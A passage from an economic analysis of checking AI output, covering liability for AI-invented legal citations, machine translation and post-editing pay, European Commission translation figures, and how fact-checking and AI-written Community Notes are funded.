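(1 − alignment) × (1 − verifiable share) × amount of AI work

Alignment is how closely the AI's work follows what people intended, on a scale from 0 to 1. If AI does all 70 tasks in the top row of the table, 45 of them are unverifiable, and alignment is 0.9, the harm equals 4.5 tasks. Firms ignore most of this harm when they do not pay for it, so they use more unverified AI than is good for society. But skipping a check can be the cheaper choice even after counting everybody's losses, as it is for the $10 check in the first example, where the error rate is 2 per cent.

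A similar conflict can arise within an organisation. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, use AI output unchecked, or check the output and redo the task after finding an error. The worker wants to succeed but also to save effort. The institution has more at stake in success and bears only part of the burden of the worker's effort.

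In the paper's illustrative numbers, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 points to the worker and 26 to the institution. The worker succeeds 75 per cent of the time and the AI 65 per cent. A worker who is too poor at spotting AI errors for checking to be worthwhile, and who would spend 2.5 points of effort doing the task by hand, delegates it to AI because the saved effort outweighs the 1.4 points lost from the lower success rate. The institution loses 2.6 points from the lower success rate and gains only 0.75 from the saved effort.

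Better AI can make the result worse. Suppose another poor checker is faster and needs only 1 point of effort to do the task by hand. With the original AI, this worker does the task by hand, because delegating would save 1 point but lose 1.4. If the AI's success rate rises to 70 per cent, delegating loses only 0.7 points, so the worker switches to the AI and the task's success rate falls from 75 to 70 per cent.

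Good checkers do much better. A worker who caught 80 per cent of the original AI's errors would reach a success rate of 86 per cent, higher than the worker or the AI could achieve alone. AI therefore widens the gap between good and poor checkers, even if they all behave rationally.

In the basic model, a small difference in skill can make a worker switch abruptly from one way of working to another. The change becomes gradual if each further increase in delegation has a larger downside, but poor checkers still delegate too much. An institution can get more workers to check by rewarding their checking effort, if it can observe that effort.

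Huang and colleagues also show how to fit the model to data, using one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician got every diagnosis right in 17 cases without AI and in 15 with it, but took about a third less time with AI. The two-case difference could easily be chance, and they present the figures as an illustration, not a test of the model.

### Liability, insurance and licensing

Liability makes whoever skipped the check pay for the harm. If the firm in the earlier example had to pay the full $400 for each mistake, the check would be worth $16 to it instead of $4, so it would check. In Catalini and colleagues' model, a firm's verification budget rises with the liability it faces and falls to the minimum when it faces none. Liability could also reduce the number of outputs, since checked reports cost more to produce.

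Insurance by itself lowers the share of output that gets checked, because a firm has less reason to prevent mistakes if an insurer pays for them. Insurance can raise that share if insurers charge less to firms that check, or refuse to cover firms that don't. Catalini and colleagues predict that AI suppliers will compete by guaranteeing results, which would give the suppliers themselves a reason to check.

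Licensing reserves certain work for qualified people, who can lose the right to practise if they are careless. This adds a possible loss of income to the other costs of a mistake. Professional rules can also require checks that would not otherwise be worth paying for.

Courts provide the best-documented example. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, two lawyers filed a document citing at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions about such material. The database grew from 149 entries in June 2025 to 690 that December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). It reached 1,455 in May 2026 and 2,184 on 10 October, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill, a legal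 data company. In Britain, a separate count of suspected and confirmed cases reached 100 in October, according to barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026).

Most entries in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves, as Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, and many record only a warning. Vaquill found that 116 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers record a professional sanction and 158 record a sum of money. The median sum was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204.

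Under the buyer's rule, a typical fine seems too small to make lawyers check. Suppose a lawyer charges $300 an hour and takes five minutes to look up each of 20 citations, so the check costs $500. If 10 per cent of AI-written briefs contain an invented case and somebody notices half of them, checking avoids an expected loss of only $150 when the penalty is $3,000. The penalty would have to exceed $10,000 to justify the check. Some penalties are that severe. In June 2026 a federal appeals court suspended two lawyers from practising before it for six months. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge ended another case as a sanction and ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations.

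The $39,000 payment moved a cost from outsiders back to the person who had caused it. Judge Linda Kevins of New York warned in January that such blunders waste the time and money of the opposing party and the court, as AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports. Some penalties are partly for what lawyers do after getting caught. One court that imposed a $2,500 penalty wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if the lawyer had been more forthcoming. Such penalties give lawyers a stronger reason to admit errors than to check for them beforehand.

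Cao argues that sanctions have worked and that lawyers now check AI-written briefs because they risk more by skipping the check, but does not measure how many do. The database can't show this either, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings contain no errors or go unchallenged. It grew by about three entries a day in the second half of 2025 and by about five a day from December 2025 to October 2026, and its growth did not speed up further after the winter. The pace may have steadied because lawyers became more careful, or because there are limits on how many such decisions judges write or Charlotin finds.

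One US state has amended its court rules to require that filings include verification that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). But a licensed person who is responsible for a document may still lack time to check it. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which a local lawyer received a brief at the last minute. The judge found that all three lawyers involved had broken professional rules but fined only the other two.

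Liability makes any effective check more valuable, whether a person or a machine does it, so the share of output that is checked can rise more than the hours people spend checking. Charlotin has built an automatic reference checker, and the Free Law Project, where Hicks writes, offers free tools for comparing AI output with court records. Such tools can quickly find a citation to a case that does not exist. Lawyers who are personally responsible for a filing also have a reason to read the real cases and check that they support the argument.

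## Translation since machine drafts became cheap

Translators were among the first office workers to compete with cheap machine drafts, so their trade is a useful case for studying how the four factors change. The evidence is patchy because the figures on volume, jobs and pay mostly describe different groups of translators.

### From translation memory to language models

Attempts to automate translation date to a 1954 experiment on an IBM 701 computer. In 1966 an American report known as ALPAC cast doubt on whether machines could translate, and research funding largely stopped for a time, according to a history by the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey.

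Long before machine drafts were good enough to use, translators had translation memory, software that stores sentences along with their human translations. When a new document contains an identical or similar sentence, the program offers the old translation. The European Commission has had such a tool since 1997, and it works well there because new EU documents often repeat the wording of earlier ones. Translation memory also led many agencies to pay a lower rate for words that match earlier work. If 400 words of a 1,000-word contract match and the agency pays half price for them, the translator earns as much as for 800 new words.

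Google Translate brought statistical machine translation to a mass audience in 2006. This method estimates the most probable translation from large collections of text that exist in both languages. The results usually conveyed the gist, often in broken grammar. Neural machine translation, which Google introduced in 2016 and 2017, uses a network that learns to translate whole sentences, and its output reads far more smoothly. A smooth sentence can still reverse the meaning of the original, so a checker can no longer find mistakes just by looking for clumsy wording. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can do many tasks besides translation, and users can specify the tone or terminology they want.

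Professional translators adopted machine translation quickly. *The status of post-editing in the language industry* cites the European Language Industry Survey (ELIS), a yearly poll of translators, agencies and language departments. ELIS put the use of machine translation in professional work at more than 30 per cent in 2023, 40 per cent in 2024 and more than 50 per cent in 2025.

### Light and full post-editing

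Post-editing means correcting a machine translation instead of translating from scratch. In light post-editing, the translator fixes only what would mislead or confuse the reader. For example, the translator restores a "not" that the machine dropped from a safety instruction, but leaves an awkward sentence alone. Full post-editing also covers style and terminology, and should produce a text as good as a careful human translation.

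The best recent figures on pay come from Belgium. Girletti and Lefer (2025), in *Survey on rates, pricing methods, and income satisfaction for translation, revision*, analysed 176 responses that freelancers gave in 2024. The table shows what agencies paid on average for English-to-French work. Revision means checking another person's translation.

| | Rate per word | Rate per hour |
|---|---|---|
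| Translation | €0.09 | €32 |
| Post-editing | €0.05 | €25 |
| Revision | €0.03 | €33 |

Girletti and Lefer give a single set of rates for post-editing, without separating light from full. Agencies mostly pay for it by the word, so a translator's hourly earnings depend heavily on which kind of edit the job requires. Suppose a translator earns €90 for translating 1,000 words in three hours, or €30 an hour, and €50 for post-editing the same text. A light edit that takes one hour earns €50 an hour, but a full edit that takes two and a half hours earns only €20 an hour. Post-editing matches the hourly rate for translation if it takes an hour and forty minutes. A bad machine draft also lowers the hourly rate, because the fee stays the same however much repair the draft needs.

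Of the 81 freelancers who named a best pricing method for post-editing, 59 chose an hourly rate. But agencies paid by the source word in 63 of the arrangements respondents described, and by the hour in only nine. Agencies also applied translation-memory discounts in 80 per cent of post-editing arrangements. Only 21 per cent of freelancers were satisfied with what they earned from agencies for post-editing, the lowest figure in the survey.

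The table gives a rough idea of how much faster post-editors must work to earn as much as translators. A translator who earns €0.09 a word needs to produce about 350 words an hour to make €32. A post-editor who earns €0.05 a word needs to produce about 635, or 80 per cent more. Agencies that pay by the hour also offer less for post-editing, though only two respondents reported an hourly rate for this language pair.

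Some pay cuts have been much deeper. In the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*, Petr Čermoch, who translates television subtitles into Czech, said that a large agency cut its rate from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it switched to post-editing. He would have to work more than three times as fast to earn the same per hour. Mark Rawson, who translates between English and Chinese, said that a thorough check requires reading the original and the machine's version side by side, and called this "two or three times harder than pure translation work" for half the pay. These accounts come from a handful of translators and describe effort rather than measured time, but they suggest a lower limit on the time per check, because the checker has to read the text in both languages however good the draft is.

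Agencies pay more per word for checking a machine's draft than for checking a human translator's. An agency that used to pay €0.09 a word for translation and €0.03 for revision, and now pays €0.05 for post-editing alone, spends two-thirds more per word on checking but 58 per cent less per word on people overall. It would have to sell 2.4 times as many words to pay translators as much in total as before. If it still has somebody revise the post-edited text, it pays €0.08 a word and would have to sell 1.5 times as many.

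Low pay also depends on how companies use the technology. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation (2025)* attributes much of the problem to their practices, including the poorly paid post-editing that online platforms impose on translators. *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI (2026)* makes a similar argument about status. An agency that regards the machine's draft as mostly finished will see the translator as someone who merely fixes it, which helps justify the lower rate.

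### The European Commission

The European Commission is one of the few organisations that publish figures for both machine and human translation. Its translation department works in all 24 official EU languages, and the Commission has run a machine translation service, eTranslation, since 2017. The Commission's *Key figures for 2025* (2026) puts eTranslation's volume at 19 million pages in its first year, 176 million in 2022, 197 million in 2023, 764 million in 2024 and 890 million in 2025. The department produced about 2.5 million pages in 2025, nearly the number eTranslation processed on an average day that year.

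Most of those machine pages never reach the department. The European Commission's *Translating for Europe* (2024) reports 124,999 registered users of eTranslation outside the EU institutions. The service is free for public administrations, universities, small businesses and charities, and many people use it only to get the general idea of a document. The Commission's own translators can choose whether to use it. Even if they had started every page in 2025 from one of its drafts, they would have checked less than 0.3 per cent of its output. Outside users may correct some of the rest, but nobody counts how much.

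The two most recent years show what happened to the people.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| eTranslation pages | 764 million | 890 million | +17% |
| Pages the department produced | 2.34 million | 2.50 million | +7% |
| of which in-house | 1.64 million | 1.60 million | −3% |
| of which outsourced | 0.70 million | 0.90 million | +28% |
| Pages the department edited | 34,281 | 48,974 | +43% |
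| Department staff | 1,944 | 1,895 | −3% |

The in-house and outsourced page counts are approximate because they are calculated from percentages that the Commission rounds, but they still show that contractors did all of the additional translation. In-house output fell slightly, in step with the number of staff, so there is no sign in these two years that better machine drafts let each employee produce more. In-house staff also check and evaluate contractors' translations, and may have spent more time on this as outsourcing grew. They edited over 40 per cent more pages of the Commission's own writing, mostly in English, although this remains a small part of their work.

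Staff numbers may have been falling for much longer. POLITICO Europe's *EU gives more power to AI translation machines* (2023) reports that the translation unit shrank by 17 per cent over the previous decade, while its workload grew from about 2 million pages in 2013 to 2.5 million in 2022. If that is right, pages per employee rose by about half. The article gives only "EU figures" as its source, without naming a document, so these numbers deserve less weight than the Commission's published totals. It attributes the reduced hiring to machine translation, but more outsourcing would also raise pages per employee.

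The department produced about as many pages in 2025 as POLITICO reported for 2022, while eTranslation's volume grew fivefold, probably mainly because price has little effect on how much the department translates. A 1958 regulation requires the EU to draft its laws in all the official languages, and every language version has equal legal force, so a mistranslated deadline in the Maltese text is a mistake in the law. Law-making accounts for 57 per cent of the department's work, and a 2016 Commission policy sets out which documents it must translate and into how many languages. Cheaper drafts do not make the EU pass more laws, so the price elasticity of demand for this kind of translation is close to zero.

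The Commission has been willing to publish unchecked drafts where less is at stake. In a pilot project announced in June 2023, it began publishing machine translations of some press releases immediately, with a disclaimer, and replacing them when the human version was ready. Readers who could not wait could use the machine translation, and human translators did the same work as before.

### Translator jobs in the United States

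Unlike most translators, Commission staff have secure jobs and a legal duty to fulfil. In the best-known study of the wider market, Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after 2010, when Google released Translate as an app. They measured use of the app in each area by online interest in the service, and found that translator employment did worse where use was higher. In his essay on the study, Frey estimates that the country added about 28,000 fewer jobs for translators and interpreters between 2010 and 2023 than it otherwise would have.

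A simple comparison between places could mislead because a city with many recent immigrants, for example, might both use Google Translate heavily and have unusual demand for interpreters. Llanos-Paredes and Frey therefore added an instrumental variable, which influences how much people use machine translation but should affect translators' jobs in no other way. They also ran placebo regressions, which test for an effect where there should be none. Both checks supported the main result.

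Gabriel Fairman, who founded the translation software company Bureau Works, objects that searches for Google Translate are a poor measure of business demand for translation. Gomes reports in *Is Google Translate Replacing Translators?* that Fairman thinks ordinary people use the service to read web pages, while the companies that buy most translation go through agencies and long-term contracts. He is right about the measure, but imprecision alone would normally make the effect on translators' jobs look smaller than it is. Searches would create a false effect only if they rose for some other reason that also reduced translators' jobs, and a valid instrument should rule that out. Fairman's other objection, that agencies can now hire translators in Brazil or Vietnam, is harder to answer, because a job that moves abroad disappears from American data just as a job lost to a machine does.

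The national figures fit the study's account reasonably well. The number of employed interpreters and translators in the United States rose 89 per cent in seven years, from 25,410 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2004*) to 47,950 (*Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2011*). Over the next twelve years it grew by less than 8 per cent, to 51,560 (*Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023*). If jobs had kept growing by the same number each year as before 2011, there would have been about 35,000 more by 2023. Some of that slowdown would surely have happened anyway, so 28,000 seems high but not absurd.

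A broader official count, which includes the self-employed, has recently fallen. Slator, a news service for the language industry, reported a count of 78,300 for 2023, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Interpreters and Translators* gives 73,900 for 2025. The Bureau expects growth of only 2 per cent by 2035. Its earlier forecasts were too optimistic. Slator reported in 2017 that the Bureau projected 80,300 jobs by 2026.

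These counts combine translators with interpreters, who work with speech or sign language in courts and hospitals, and for whom the Bureau still sees growing demand in some areas. Written translation has therefore probably done worse than the combined group. The group's median wage was $60,170 in May 2025, well above the $50,980 median for all occupations. Yet the Financial Times found that translators now typically earn less than the average for the whole economy. Both can be true because a few very high earners pull the economy-wide average far above the median. Neither figure is much of a guide to freelancers' pay, since the official wage data leave out the self-employed.

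Online marketplaces offer evidence on freelancers that does not depend on searches for Google Translate. *Does AI Replace Labor (yet)?* used Google's switch to neural translation as a natural experiment and found that translation jobs on a large freelance platform dropped considerably for the languages the new system covered. The drop was larger for standardised work than for creative work. *AI and Jobs (2023)* compared translators on another platform with similar freelancers in construction design, and found that translators took on 9 per cent fewer jobs after the release of ChatGPT. The Financial Times cites a fall of almost 50 per cent in new translation projects on the main marketplaces over the two years after the release. The two figures are compatible because the first covers jobs per translator and the second covers all advertised projects.

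### What translators and agencies report

European translators describe a shrinking market. In ELIS Research's *European Language Industry Survey 2025* (2025), language companies for the first time expected the whole industry to decline as well as their own business, and almost a quarter of independent translators were considering giving up freelance work. ELIS Research warns that the answers are opinions, mostly from freelancers and small companies, and that the general mood influences them. Translators again reported less work in the survey's 2026 edition, although business grew in entertainment, arts and culture (Bowker and Rodrigues, *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI*, 2026).

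Company accounts support the gloomy view, at least up to 2024. HitHorizons' *Europe’s Language Services in Decline* reports that the revenue of European translation and interpreting companies fell by 11 per cent between 2022 and 2024, to €5.6 billion, while their workforce fell by 5 per cent. Revenue per employee therefore fell, as one would expect if prices dropped faster than companies cut jobs. HitHorizons, which sells company data, found that the 30 largest firms lost over a third of their revenue and the others grew, whereas ELIS Research cites outside research suggesting that large international companies were suffering less.

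In late 2025, Bowker and Rodrigues surveyed members of Quebec's professional association of translators about their work, and they presented the results to the European Association for Machine Translation. Most of those who took a position said their work was moving from translation to post-editing. Of 197 respondents, 29 per cent were thinking of leaving the profession because of AI and another 18 per cent were undecided. Only 175 of about 2,750 members completed the questionnaire, and nearly half of those who reported their experience had worked for more than 20 years, so the results may not represent newer translators.

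Even so, post-editing has not become most translators' main job. A British survey that Bowker and Rodrigues cite found that it made up 23.5 per cent of respondents' work on average, and more than half for nearly a fifth of them. In a Belgian survey, about half of respondents did not offer post-editing, and freelancers who did said it made up 27 per cent of their workload. ELIS found machine translation in a much larger share of professional work, 50 per cent or more, so translators evidently also use machine drafts in work that isn't called post-editing, for instance by consulting one while writing their own version. In a French survey from 2022, 57 per cent turned down post-editing because they found it uninteresting or badly paid.

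China's 2026 industry report comes closest to dividing the whole market by translation method. *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* (樊, 2026) reports its figures as given in a speech by Peng Tianyang, who heads a translation school in Beijing. Companies in China deliver nearly 30 per cent of translation tasks entirely by machine and about 40 per cent by machine translation with post-editing. The remaining 30 per cent or so presumably includes translation by people from scratch. The industry's output by value fell in 2025, but Peng said the statistics exclude technology companies that sell AI translation. The number of people working in translation, about 6.9 million, was still growing by 0.9 per cent a year.

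The Chinese shares make it possible to estimate how much demand would have to grow to keep translators busy. Suppose each task used to take a person ten hours, and post-editing takes six. Of every 100 tasks, 30 now need no human time, the 40 that are post-edited take 240 hours, and the 30 still translated by a person take 300. The total has fallen from 1,000 hours to 540, so translators would need 85 per cent more tasks to work as many hours as before. They would spend almost half of those hours checking machine drafts.

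### Why so little of the new volume became paid checking

Output volume rose sharply, and the share that was checked fell almost as sharply. The entire output of the Commission's translation department was equivalent to about 1.4 per cent of eTranslation's volume in 2022 and less than 0.3 per cent in 2025, so its translators cannot have checked a larger share of the machine pages than that. China's figures cover work that customers pay for, so the checked share is much higher, but machines now do almost a third of those tasks alone.

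Most of the new volume exists only because nobody has to pay for checking it. If a page contains 250 words and post-editing costs €0.05 a word, as it does for Belgian agencies, post-editing all 890 million eTranslation pages from 2025 would have cost about €11 billion. That is roughly twice the European industry's 2024 revenue in HitHorizons' data. A small exporter who wants to understand a Finnish customer's e-mail will use a free translation, but would be unlikely to pay €12.50 for a corrected one. Without machine translation, the exporter would probably have asked the customer to write in English.

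Translation split into two products, unchecked and checked, whereas the consultancy in the earlier example checked every report and so could never sell one for less than the cost of the check. Unchecked translation became nearly free, and its use grew enormously. Checked translation became cheaper too, but its price still includes the cost of a person reading both texts, so its volume has grown much less. The Commission's volume of checked translation has hardly grown since 2022, because the law fixes most of the demand.

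Some unchecked translation also replaces work that people used to do. The Financial Times reports that more companies are dropping post-editing because they are satisfied with the unedited machine output. The buyer's rule predicts this when errors become rarer and a mistake costs little. Post-editing can therefore be a temporary stage for some kinds of text. A company may replace the translator with a post-editor, then drop the post-editor a few years later.

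It is less clear how the time per check has changed. Post-editing takes less time than translating, or agencies could not have cut their rates so much, but the higher word rate for post-editing suggests that a machine's draft still takes longer to check than a colleague's. The human share of checking does not seem to have fallen much. Quality-control software helps translators find inconsistent terms, but agencies still generally hire a person to correct drafts.

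Hours of paid checking have probably increased in translation, because post-editing was once rare and now makes up about a quarter of many freelancers' work. But much of this checking replaced better-paid translation by the same people. Judging by the job and revenue figures, the volume of checked text does not seem to have grown enough to make up for both fewer hours per text and lower pay. Demand for checking has held up best where mistakes are expensive or embarrassing. Peng says that no reputable Chinese publisher prints unedited machine translations, and the European Commission still pays people to produce every language version of an EU law.

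## Fact-checking and who pays for it

Unlike translation customers, who usually pay for the work they order, readers of fact-checks almost never pay for them. Fact-checkers depend instead on platforms, donors and governments, which can cut their funding even while the need for checking grows.

### The steps of a fact-check

A fact-checker starts by choosing a claim that is specific enough to test and important enough to be worth the time. For example, a checker can test "unemployment has doubled since 2023" but not "the government has failed". The checker then looks for evidence, such as official statistics or the original version of an edited video. After judging whether the claim is true, false or misleading, the checker publishes the verdict with its sources.

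AI mainly speeds up fact-checkers' search for evidence and their writing. The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) draws on survey responses from 141 organisations that follow the network's code of principles. Of those that described their use of AI, 77 per cent used it for research, 56 per cent for translation and 31 per cent for writing or editing.

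AI is worse at deciding what deserves a correction. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, built a system that wrote corrections for posts flagged by users of the social network X. One model searched for evidence, and another decided whether to write a correction. It skipped 29 per cent of the posts because they seemed unlikely to mislead anyone and 7 per cent because the evidence was too thin. Even so, people who criticised a correction called it unnecessary in 37 per cent of their ratings if the AI had written it, compared with 26 per cent for human-written corrections on the same posts. Often the system had taken a joke or an opinion literally.

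### Why readers don't pay

A fact-check is close to what economists call a public good. One person reading it doesn't stop others from reading it, and it is hard to keep out people who haven't paid. Suppose a check costs $500 and saves each of 10,000 people $1 by stopping them from acting on a rumour. It is worth $10,000 in total, but no reader would pay more than $1, and each can hope that somebody else will pay. The buyer's rule for deciding when to check therefore fails, because no single buyer bears enough of the loss. Fact-checkers also want their corrections to reach as many people as the rumours do, and 96 per cent of the organisations in the survey have no paywall.

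Fact-checking organisations got an average of 46 per cent of their revenue from grants in 2025, 34 per cent from Meta and 5 per cent from TikTok. These figures are rough, since the averages for all the sources listed add up to about 128 per cent. More than half got at least half of their income from a single source. Government funding is unreliable. The end of the US aid agency USAID cut media funding around the world, and 29 per cent of the organisations reported pressure or interference from government authorities.

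### Fewer organisations and less money

The Duke Reporters' Lab, a journalism research centre at Duke University, keeps a census of active fact-checking projects. The figures for 2008 and 2022 come from Duke Reporters' Lab (2023), and the others from Ryan (2026), in *2026 census*.

| Date | Active fact-checking projects |
|---|---|
| 2008 | 11 |
| End of 2016 | about 180 |
| 2022 | 424 |
| 2024 | 464 |
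| End of 2025 | 441 |
| June 2026 | 437 |

The Lab revises its old totals when it finds projects it had missed, so small differences between censuses mean little. The decline since 2024 is real but modest. In 2025 ten projects opened and more than 30 stopped publishing, among them Logically Facts, which had lost its income from Meta and TikTok. The Washington Post dropped its Fact Checker column after almost 20 years. Growth had already slowed sharply in 2022, well before Meta cut its funding and before most people had used a chatbot, so neither the cuts nor chatbots can explain the whole slowdown.

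Fact-checkers' finances worsened faster than the number of projects fell. According to the International Fact-Checking Network, 45 per cent of organisations lost revenue in 2025, and 76 per cent described themselves as financially vulnerable or in crisis. The share adding full-time staff fell from 43 per cent in 2024 to 23 per cent in 2025, while the share cutting them rose from 15 to 38 per cent. The survey does not give total employment, so the number of jobs lost is unknown.

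Audiences grew at 62 per cent of the organisations in the same year, so readers had not lost interest. If readers had paid, that growth would have brought in money for more checkers.

### Meta ends its US programme

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, used to pay independent fact-checkers to assess posts in the United States. In January 2025, days before Donald Trump returned to office, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that Meta would replace them with notes written by users. He called this a return to free expression. Meta began testing the notes in March and ended the US fact-checking programme about three weeks later, when the first notes appeared.

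Meta still pays fact-checkers in other countries, but the money is less reliable than before. The share of surveyed organisations in its programme fell from 61 per cent in 2024 to 56 per cent in 2025, and Meta's average share of their revenue fell from 45.5 to 34.3 per cent. Of the participants that reported how much of their income came from Meta, 38 per cent got more than half from it. These figures are all shares rather than amounts, so they don't show how much money left the field.

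In September 2026 Meta began testing user-written notes in 16 Latin American countries. It will not show the notes to the public during the test, and its paid fact-checking programme there continues for now. Engadget's *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* (2026) quotes the company's plan for a full launch, which includes "transitioning our third-party fact checking program". Meta's Oversight Board, which the company funds to review its decisions, urged it not to treat notes as a direct replacement for fact-checking.

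Meta says that on a given day it now labels twice as many American posts as it did under its old fact-checking programme. But Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found notes on only 3.0 per cent of the Instagram posts that the news agency AFP's American bureau had fact-checked since April 2025. On X the figure was 20.5 per cent. Both claims can be true if users and professionals choose different posts. The comparison takes AFP's choices as its standard, and AFP would probably also score badly if it were tested on how many of the noted posts it had checked. Still, the posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines and voter fraud, which suggests that Meta's volunteers are not doing the work it used to pay fact-checkers to do.

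### How Community Notes works

Meta copied its system from X, which has published far more data. On X, a contributor who thinks a post is misleading writes a short note, usually with a link to a source. Other contributors rate the note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. An algorithm uses the ratings to determine whether the note appears below the post for everyone on X.

The algorithm does not count votes. It looks for agreement among people who usually disagree, by fitting a model of roughly this form to everybody's ratings:

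predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

If left-leaning raters like a note and right-leaning raters dislike it, the model can attribute those ratings to slant, so the note's helpfulness score stays low. If both groups like the note, slant cannot account for the ratings and the score rises. X shows notes whose score passes a threshold. The model also pulls scores towards zero when a note has few ratings, so in practice a note needs about ten ratings before it can appear.

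According to *Needs More Ratings* (2026), an earlier study found that X never shows a Community Note on 91 per cent of the posts for which somebody has proposed one. Some notes never appear because they are bad or one-sided, and others because too few people rate them.

### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, outside developers have been able to run AI systems that propose Community Notes on X. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) had recommended the division of labour X adopted, in which both people and AI write notes but only people rate them.

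Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe the process in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. They work for SpaceXAI, which runs both the programme and its largest AI writer. A new AI writer must pass automatic quality tests on 50 notes before people see any of its work. After that, its daily quota depends on its hit rate, which is the number of notes found helpful minus the number found unhelpful, divided by all notes that received enough attention. A hit rate of 10 per cent allows 50 notes a day, and 20 per cent allows 500.

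SpaceXAI's own note writer uses automated filters to discard most of its work before people rate any of it. Over four weeks in June 2026, the largest feed contained about 683,000 posts that users had flagged or questioned. A prediction model screened out 83 per cent of them as unlikely to end up with a visible note. The writer drafted notes for 77,000 of the rest, and other models rejected every draft for 88 per cent of those posts. People were asked to rate notes on the remaining 9,000 posts, of which 946 ended up with a visible note. Smaller feeds of posts with stronger signals from users brought the total to about 3,600 posts with visible notes.

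AI's share of visible notes has grown quickly. The Columbia Journalism Review reported an early count of 5 to 10 per cent a day. By May 2026, eight AI accounts were writing half of all visible notes, according to Indicator, a publication about digital deception. Indicator expressed concern that a few anonymous operators now control so much of a community project. In June, SpaceXAI's writer alone produced 52 per cent.

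Miller and colleagues say these notes add to human work, because only AI had proposed notes on 42 per cent of the posts with a visible note. Judging by their figures, AI may also have replaced some human work. The number of notes becoming visible each day rose 86 per cent between the launch and September 2026. If AI still wrote at least 52 per cent of these notes, people wrote at most 0.48 × 1.86 = 0.89 times as many per day as before the launch, a fall of at least 11 per cent.

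In two studies, AI-written Community Notes were probably a little better than human ones, though far from twice as good. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a think-tank study of data from September 2025 to March 2026, found that 18.0 per cent of AI notes became visible, against 8.9 per cent of human ones, but the AI systems and the people were mostly writing about different posts. In Li and Bakker's test on a shared set of posts, the human notes did better, at 18 per cent against 13 per cent, partly because people had usually written first and collected more ratings. Among raters who had seen every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher. When AI and human notes were compared directly, 71 per cent of the comparisons were ties, and the AI note won 54 per cent of the rest.

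### Speed, coverage and accuracy

Community notes can appear sooner than professional fact-checks, but they often still come too late. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found that half of the posts that got a helpful note got it after more than 15.3 hours, and the average delay was 65.7 hours. Historically, about 80 per cent of a post's engagement had happened by the time its note appeared. A professional check can take hours to weeks of work. Research cited by Miller and colleagues found that community notes were faster than professional checks, although on common topics they tended to build on work professionals had already done.

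AI has sped up writing notes more than judging them. SpaceXAI's AI writer was the first to propose a note on 60 per cent of the posts where someone else also proposed one. People still have to judge each note, and the R Street Institute found that the median wait for a verdict was almost the same for AI notes (6.0 hours) as for human ones (6.3 hours).

Coverage is especially thin in smaller languages. *Community Notes* (2025) found that in 42 of the 48 languages with fewer than 100 notes, raters had not found any note helpful. Professional fact-checkers work in about 70 languages, but they also cover only a tiny fraction of posts.

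The best evidence on accuracy comes from a study of notes on COVID-19 vaccines, in which medical professionals judged about 97 per cent of the notes they examined entirely accurate. The study covered one subject with well-established sources and predates AI writers. In Li and Bakker's data, critical raters called AI notes incorrect about as often as human notes. But raters can be wrong, and a note that people of all political views find helpful may still be false. No comparable figure exists for the accuracy of professional checks, but earlier research found that notes and professionals agreed far more often than they disagreed.

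Professionals also supply some of the evidence that AI notes cite. In the same study, AI notes cited the fact-checking site Snopes more than five times as often as human notes did, and Reuters almost five times as often. AI writing and professional fact-checking are therefore complements to some extent, but the professionals don't necessarily get paid for the extra use. Only 2.9 per cent of the organisations in the International Fact-Checking Network's survey had a formal agreement with an AI company. If fact-checking organisations close, AI writers will have fewer reliable sources to cite.

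### Volunteers' time

Community Notes relies on unpaid human checkers, but it uses a lot of their time. The R Street Institute counted 304 ratings for each AI note that became visible and 908 for each human one, including ratings spent on notes that failed. If a rating takes a minute and a half, as the institute assumes, that comes to 7.6 hours of human time per visible AI note and 22.7 per visible human note. Many of those ratings were probably unnecessary, since ten can be enough. Even so, the totals suggest that the system uses as much human time per published correction as many professional checks do. Over the seven months of the study, ratings would have taken about 840,000 hours, the full-time work of roughly 700 people.

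This supply of free labour has stopped growing. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) found that contributors and AI systems submitted 1.59 times as many notes in the first half of 2026 as in the previous half-year, while ratings per note fell by 35 per cent. Easier drafting produced far more notes to judge, but the total number of ratings barely changed (1.59 × 0.65 ≈ 1.03). The programme's best response so far has been to have machines filter out weak notes before volunteers rate them. SpaceXAI's writer submitted 41 per cent of all notes in June but received only 22 per cent of the ratings.

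### How much false content is there?

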